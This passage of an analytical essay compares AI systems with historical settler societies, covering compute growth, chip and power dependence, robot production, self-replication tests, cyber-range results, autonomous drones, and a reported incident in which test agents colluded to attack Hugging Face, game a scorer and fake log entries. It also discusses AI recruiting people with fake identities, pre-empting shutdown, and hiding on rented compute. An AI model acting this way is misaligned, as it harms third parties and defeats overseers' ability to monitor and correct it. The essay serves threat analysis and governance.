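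Growth in sales of raw computing capacity has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the table's total at 3.3-fold a year, but that figure includes the surge of 2023. Even if the number of agents grew only as fast as recent chip sales, it would double about six times as fast as Ohio's population did.

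### What the example assumes

The calculation is for a model that stays the same all year. Companies often use new hardware to run larger models, which usually need more compute per copy. If the best model at the end of the year needed twice as much compute per copy as the old one, the number of copies would grow 2.3 times over the year, doubling every ten months. There would be fewer copies than if the model had stayed the same, but each would be more capable. In Ohio, by contrast, a settler in 1810 was much like a settler in 1800.

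Reducing the cost of training a model does not necessarily reduce the cost of running it, so estimates of progress in training efficiency don't belong in c. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Multiplying that figure by 4.6 would count some of the same improvement in chips twice. The fall in cost is still good evidence that the number of copies could grow by more than a factor of 4.6 a year for work that an older or smaller model can do.

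The index also measures what the hardware should be able to do. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 did only about half the predicted work. A shortfall of that size would roughly halve N, but it would not change the doubling time if it was the same in both years.

### How many workers

Several researchers have tried to convert computing power into an equivalent number of workers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". It divided the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that OpenAI's models produced in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day. The models produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day, and a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 in eight hours. That division alone would make the models equal to 80 million people.

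But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a rough guess at the computing power of a human brain gives about 100,000. All these figures cover only tasks AI could already do.

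Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a newer estimate for the whole industry. They used the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build and how many agents those chips could run. They estimated 33 to 171 million agents at once with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. If the 33 to 171 million agents all worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could hold up some of the hardware, and that companies will also use part of it to train new models.

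A count of copies also leaves out speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency during 2027, so it is much more speculative than an estimate based on memory shipments.

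### Why a copy is not a settler

Unlike a settler, who could own a farm, vote and raise children without asking anyone, an AI copy has no legal right to do any of these things. It runs on a company's machine, and the company can stop it and use the machine for something else. Copies can multiply only if somebody gives them more hardware or they obtain it themselves.

Settlers also strengthened their side without much coordination, whereas a million AI agents working on one problem have to divide the work and combine the results. In a 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of coordinating could limit progress even with millions of AI researchers. Agents answering a million separate customers don't need to coordinate, so adding agents would help much more in some jobs than in others.

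Settlers' numbers mattered most in keeping land after a war. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that land would be work that people had stopped doing and could not easily take back. 100 million agents doing jobs people still know how to do would therefore be easier to displace than a much smaller number running systems that nobody else understood.

### Chips and memory

Indigenous forces usually had more trouble with supply than settlers did. Great Lakes hunters needed a colonial power's gunpowder, and the Waikato war parties had to grow their own food. AI systems are in a similar position now, because they need chips, electricity, cooling, and technicians to replace broken parts.

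Chips are the hardest of these to replace. An advanced AI chip uses special packaging to join a processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025. Little was left to divert from other buyers, so further growth requires new production.

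Memory is likely to stay scarce. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents are part of the reason. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85 per cent of the tokens that agents use come from text they have already processed. Reusing that text takes little computation, but the chips have to hold it in memory. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

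In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that the Dutch company ASML will be the biggest constraint on scaling AI compute by 2030. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This suggests that an AI system could determine how many new chips are made by controlling just a few places, and that people could do the same by closing them.

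### Electricity

People disagree more about whether electricity will limit AI. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, treats power as a growing constraint and rates systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt. With that measure, the formula for copies becomes

N = power available × agents per megawatt

A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore still run more agents each time it installs better chips. Patel thinks the United States will be able to supply the power it needs. Growth at the largest single sites supports him so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

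A chip shortage would slow the growth in the number of AI copies but wouldn't stop those already running. A power cut would stop them once the batteries and backup generators ran out. So people's control over electricity matters more in an emergency, while control over chip production matters more over several years.

### A safeguard that might not last

Some people find this dependence reassuring. An AI system that drove out or killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. They argue that, whatever its goals, the system would have to keep people alive and cooperative as long as only people could do the physical work. Others argue that this safeguard will last only until robots can do that work, and that AI could make that happen sooner.

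Robots are now far from having the settlers' advantage in numbers and supply. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
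| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is probably a poor guide, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Epoch AI also reports that today's robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, and that developers rarely show them coping with new tasks without retraining. A robot can partly make up for its slowness by working 20 hours a day, but one that can't handle an unfamiliar fault would be little use for repairing a power station.

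Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. Robots, unlike software, have to be built in factories from physical parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the present supply would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

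If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Billions of people do physical work, so at these rates AI systems would still need human workers in the early 2030s.

Chipmaking would probably be among the last jobs that robots took over completely. Chipmakers work in nanometres, a thousand times smaller than the micrometre tolerances of gear reducers, and depend on specialist suppliers in many countries. But machines already do much of the work inside a chip factory. Robots would still have to replace the engineers and technicians who keep it running, but there are far fewer of them than there are manual workers worldwide.

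### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière deliberately left out robots that build more robots. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have focused on this possibility since 2025 and call the result an "industrial explosion". In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots and factories make more of themselves without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss an argument that physical industry could eventually double every week, and how far natural resources would limit that growth.

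How long people would have to respond depends on that doubling time. Ten million robots that doubled in number every year would pass a billion in less than seven years, which might give people time to change course. If they doubled every week, they would pass a billion in less than seven weeks, leaving almost no time.

Weekly doubling is hard to accept on present evidence. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest factory projects on record, took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production. Some living things copy themselves in days, so physics allows it, but none of them makes computer chips. A doubling time of about a year is easier to imagine, because companies already build factories that quickly and robots could work on several at once.

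The first stage is more relevant to the safeguard because it needs no robots. AI systems could direct human workers through ordinary companies, which would pay them to build power lines and chip factories. Each worker might be content with the job even if the result was a supply chain that no longer needed workers. Ngāti Maniapoto faced something similar in the King Country, where they could not undo the railway after the government broke its promises.

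AI systems' dependence on human labor protects people today and probably will for several more years, but it is not permanent. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate physical work, regardless of any AI system's goals. To preserve the protection, people would have to keep doing some essential jobs themselves, even while competitors automated theirs.

### Copying without permission

An AI system could also try to increase its numbers by copying itself, without its owner's permission, onto hardware that people maintain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the abilities this would require. A model would need to obtain money or computing power, get its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), start a copy elsewhere and keep it running.

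In 2025, the institute reported that the best models could do many of the separate steps in simplified tests, such as renting servers or copying files past weak security. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that could survive attempts to remove them. The institute did not think those models posed a credible threat of replicating themselves, but it found that they were improving quickly. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the 2025 results don't show that the remaining steps are still too hard.

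An escaped system would not gain chips by copying itself, so its C in the formula would be only the hardware it could rent, steal or hide on. A thousandth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate would run about 33,000 to 171,000 copies of a leading model. That would be a large workforce for a criminal group, but it would still depend on electricity supplied by others.

Hiding that much activity would be difficult but might be possible. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they closely monitored how customers used their machines, an escaped system would have to rely mainly on compute owned by others. But a system that paid its bills using a stolen identity might look like any other customer.

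### Cutting the supply

Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, which should make AI much easier to cut off than a settler society whose home country was out of reach. A government with authority over all five could order them to turn the chips off, though this would work only if they obeyed. All five are American, so only the United States has this option.

The order would be expensive for the people who gave it. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found in 2026 that one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The AI boom raised spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks from 0.7 per cent of American GDP to 1.4 per cent in early 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40 per cent of America's economic growth in the first three quarters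 of 2025.

These figures measure two different kinds of reliance. If construction stopped, it could cause a recession, but hospitals and banks would keep working. If the AI systems themselves stopped, the effect would be worse if people no longer knew how to do the work. Most people still know how, because they were doing it a few years ago. A company whose youngest staff had never worked without AI would find it much harder to go back.

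A government could also stop production of new chips and leave existing ones running. That would be less disruptive at first, but it would not reduce the number of copies already at work, and better software could still increase that number. The same factories also make chips for cars, phones and medical equipment. In a separate estimate of the effects of a crisis in Taiwan, Epoch AI found that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to interruptions in chip supply. Such unequal exposure might make it hard for countries to agree on a worldwide halt.

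The least disruptive response would be to shut down one model and switch its users to another. Companies can already do this when a model misbehaves, as long as they notice the problem and trust the replacement. This response would fail if several models had the same fault, or if nobody could tell which model was responsible.

South Africa pushed Rhodesia into peace talks by cutting off its fuel, but Amherst's restrictions on gunpowder helped start Pontiac's War while the Great Lakes nations still had some powder left. An AI system that expected people to cut off its electricity might also act first, so a gradual or publicly threatened shutdown could be more dangerous than a sudden one.

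People could make a shutdown of AI systems less disruptive by preparing for it. Hospitals, banks and power companies could keep older software working and regularly rehearse running without AI, as many already rehearse for power cuts. These rehearsals would have to become a habit before anyone needed them. Neolin's followers had only about two years to relearn the bow before Pontiac's War began.

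## Force, division and allies: AI systems compared with settlers

If a government ordered its data centres to shut down tomorrow, AI systems would have no soldiers to stop it. People own the weapons, whereas on the Queensland frontier the settlers had the better ones. But AI systems could still do harm by breaking into the computers that people depend on, and they became much better at this in 2026.

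### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into.

| Range | What it simulates | Models that solved it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first in April 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts by May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | A newer version of Mythos Preview, by May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
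| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December 2026 | Every completed run |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models had to find their own way into the hardest cyber range because its designers had not planted one. They started with a network connection but no passwords. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to take control of the fictional company's research computers. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

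AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete four times out of five, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded that trend.

The Zero Energy result is weaker evidence about organisations with good defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the router's settings also made the attack easier. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK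 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra escaped from a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

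*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, is more cautious. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the hardest. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, although the two tests used different targets. Astra was also no better than its predecessor at evading detection, and people can stop an attack more easily if they notice it early.

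### From computers to weapons

None of these tests involved physical force. The closest was Cooling Tower, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on industrial control systems. These systems run equipment such as pumps and valves. A real attack of this kind could kill people, but it would not give an AI system control of a country. If it damaged the power grid, it might also cut off the electricity the AI system needed.

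Armies could give AI systems much more direct access to force. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched several drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that one drone's software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three civilians. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers.

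Such weapons still seem to be exceptional. Russia and Ukraine routinely use drones that steer themselves for the last few seconds, but a person normally picks the target first. Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* cites a monitoring group, Autonomous Weapons Watch, which by August 2026 had seen no weapon in routine service that did everything from detecting a target to hitting it without people.

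The Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous only in a narrow sense. People chose the area, armed the drone and launched it, and it recognised targets with a type of minicomputer that costs as little as $249. It had no radio link, so its operators could not call it back, and an AI system elsewhere could not have taken control of it in flight.

Software that helps officers plan a war may pose a greater risk. Armies increasingly use AI to rank targets, assign weapons and recommend strikes. Governor Grey persuaded London to send regiments to New Zealand, partly by reporting invented plots. An AI system that officers trusted for intelligence might similarly get a human army to fight for it by reporting false threats.

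People have a large advantage in physical force for now, but they could lose part of it without a battle if they let AI systems direct their weapons and stopped checking the results.

### The Hugging Face incident

Tecumseh spent years travelling between nations to build his confederacy, whereas in July 2026 more than fifty AI agents joined a group within hours of its first message. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

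OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

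The agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work so that they could fool it. Getting a passing score is a much smaller aim than taking over a country. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Recruiters looked for agents with little time or computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but might help the group. An agent whose run is about to end has much less to lose than Tecumseh's warriors, who each decided whether a battle was worth the risk.

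Investigators also looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. In their written reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but judged that it would help the group's research.

However, some agents got in one another's way, and disagreements sometimes turned into open conflict. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not installed. Activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators.

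Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, but the investigators say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Would AI systems stay united?

The agents in this incident had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. They worked for one company, took the same kind of test and faced the same scorer. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating helped. If so, agents with unrelated jobs would have little reason to cooperate, and those working for competing companies might obstruct one another. But a single company can give the same task to very many copies of an agent.

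Developers can also train models to behave differently. In an OpenAI test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software that others supply to it. The two tests measured different behaviour, so training may have solved one problem but not the other.

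AI systems planning to act together would also have difficulty keeping their plans secret. The agents in the July incident left more than 70,000 messages and files that people could read afterwards. But they also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained small faked entries, and a more capable group might hide more.

People have rivalries of their own, and some already use AI against one another. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Companies also compete to release models first, which gives each a reason to spend less time on safety testing.

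How much AI unity matters depends on how people might lose control. A sudden attack would require close coordination among AI systems, and the July incident is weak evidence that they could manage it. Gradually taking over jobs and decisions would require hardly any coordination, just as settlers could keep taking land while quarrelling among themselves. In the gradual case, human division could be as damaging as Indigenous division was, even if AI systems never cooperated.

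### Recruiting people

AI systems would need human helpers until they had their own soldiers and repair crews. Kokotajlo's account of Cortés, who took Tenochtitlan with a largely Indigenous army, suggests they might find such helpers.

In December 2025 *Science* published a study of AI persuasion by AISI and university researchers, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Models were more persuasive when trained to persuade or told to rely on facts and evidence, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. The study is weak evidence about recruitment, because changing someone's opinion about a policy in a short conversation is much easier than getting them to act against their own country.

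Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents in a 2026 AISI test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept it. Nobody had authorised this. An AI system can invent a crowd of supporters with very little effort, and this may work on people who would not be swayed by argument.

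The settler wars suggest that practical offers can matter more than eloquence in winning allies. Te Arawa and other kūpapa fought on the government's side for their own reasons, including arms, pay and old rivalries. An AI system could offer wages, useful advice or help against a competitor, and many of the people it recruited might not know whose plan they were serving. Colonial governments had to negotiate with a limited number of leaders, whereas a model can talk to millions of people at once, so recruitment could divide people faster than it divided Indigenous peoples.

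### Rival AI systems as allies

The Great Lakes nations kept much of their independence while France and Britain competed to ally with them. People might be able to use one AI system against another in the same way, as long as no single system is far ahead.

For now, the leading models are fairly close. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every T months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks

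2^(−L/T)

times as long as the leader can. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for T, the open models could handle tasks between about 36 and 55 per cent as long. That is close enough to be useful for many kinds of defence. But a small gap can also be decisive, as Zero Energy showed when both Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

People already use AI systems to watch other AI systems. OpenAI runs automated classifiers that read Astra's reasoning and can stop Astra if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the agents' records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the test. They had little choice because there were roughly 1,300 records, each extremely long, but they often found the model's analysis unreliable.

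People have more control over AI allies than Pontiac had over France. They can test a model before relying on it and replace it if it performs badly. The middle ground lasted because the French and their Indigenous neighbours needed each other, and AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity.

That need might not last, and rival empires were poor protectors once their interests changed, as the peace treaties of 1763 and 1783 showed. Advanced AI systems might likewise gain more from a deal with one another than from competing. Models trained in similar ways might also share a fault that none of them reported. People with several competing systems are in a better position than Māori, who had no rival empire to turn to, but relying on those systems alone would be dangerous.

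### Bargaining with AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest that people could make peace with AI systems directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) they consider an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Both sides might prefer peace, but people could switch the system off or retrain it, and the system might try to disable them before they do. Each therefore has a reason to strike first, and neither can rely on the other's promise not to.

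Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then profit from many small trades, and either side would lose that income if it started a fight. Courts would enforce the contracts, so neither side would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

A simple calculation shows when this could work. Suppose trade is worth v a year to the AI system, and the chance that it continues from one year to the next is p. The expected value of all the trade is

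v + pv + p²v + … = v / (1 − p)

The system does better by keeping the peace if peace is worth more to it than A, the amount it could expect to gain by attacking. When v is 1, peace is worth 10 if p is 0.9 but only 2 if p is 0.5. The same calculation applies to people deciding whether to keep their side of the bargain.

The history of treaties shows how all three numbers can change. Gold made the Black Hills worth more to the United States than its promise to the Lakota. The fur trade had given colonial powers a reason to stay on good terms with Indigenous hunters, but settlers who wanted farmland needed those hunters much less. For AI, A would rise as systems became more powerful, and v would fall as robots learned to do more of people's work. Each broken promise would also lower p.

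Courts might not be a reliable safeguard either. The Native Land Court made it easier for the government to buy Māori land. AI systems that could own property might also legally gain control of much of the economy.

At first, though, people would control the courts, and AI systems would have more reason to fear broken promises. A government that expected to remain stronger might see no need to honour a contract with an AI system. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore depends on people binding themselves while they are still stronger, which settler governments seldom did for long.

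A temporary bargain could still be useful. The King Country's boundary held for about twenty years. If a bargain with AI systems lasted as long, people could use the time to learn how to inspect and control those systems, but they would need to do so before the balance of power changed.

### Agreements among people in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have begun to talk about its dangers. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that their first meeting would take place by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), they also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models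 before release.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account explains how each country would check the other's compliance, and an agreement limited to "major" operations could still allow smaller attacks like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

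Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions might slow Chinese development, but they also give China a stronger reason to build chips that the United States cannot cut off.

Most countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons. tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* reports that in October 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations. The states with the most to give up were the least willing to commit themselves. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, and China abstained.

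Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. Two weeks is only about a tenth of the 4.7 months that AISI estimated it took for the length of hacking tasks to double. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy faster and more cheaply than the first Astra.

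If an AI company pauses alone, a competitor may go ahead and take the profit, which is the problem Tecumseh saw in land sales. But slowing the most advanced AI would require agreement from far fewer parties than his ban on land sales did, mainly two governments and a few companies. That puts people in a better position than the Great Lakes nations were in, if they act while the number of parties is still small.

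The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement and has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. He would have to win over Trump, who told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).
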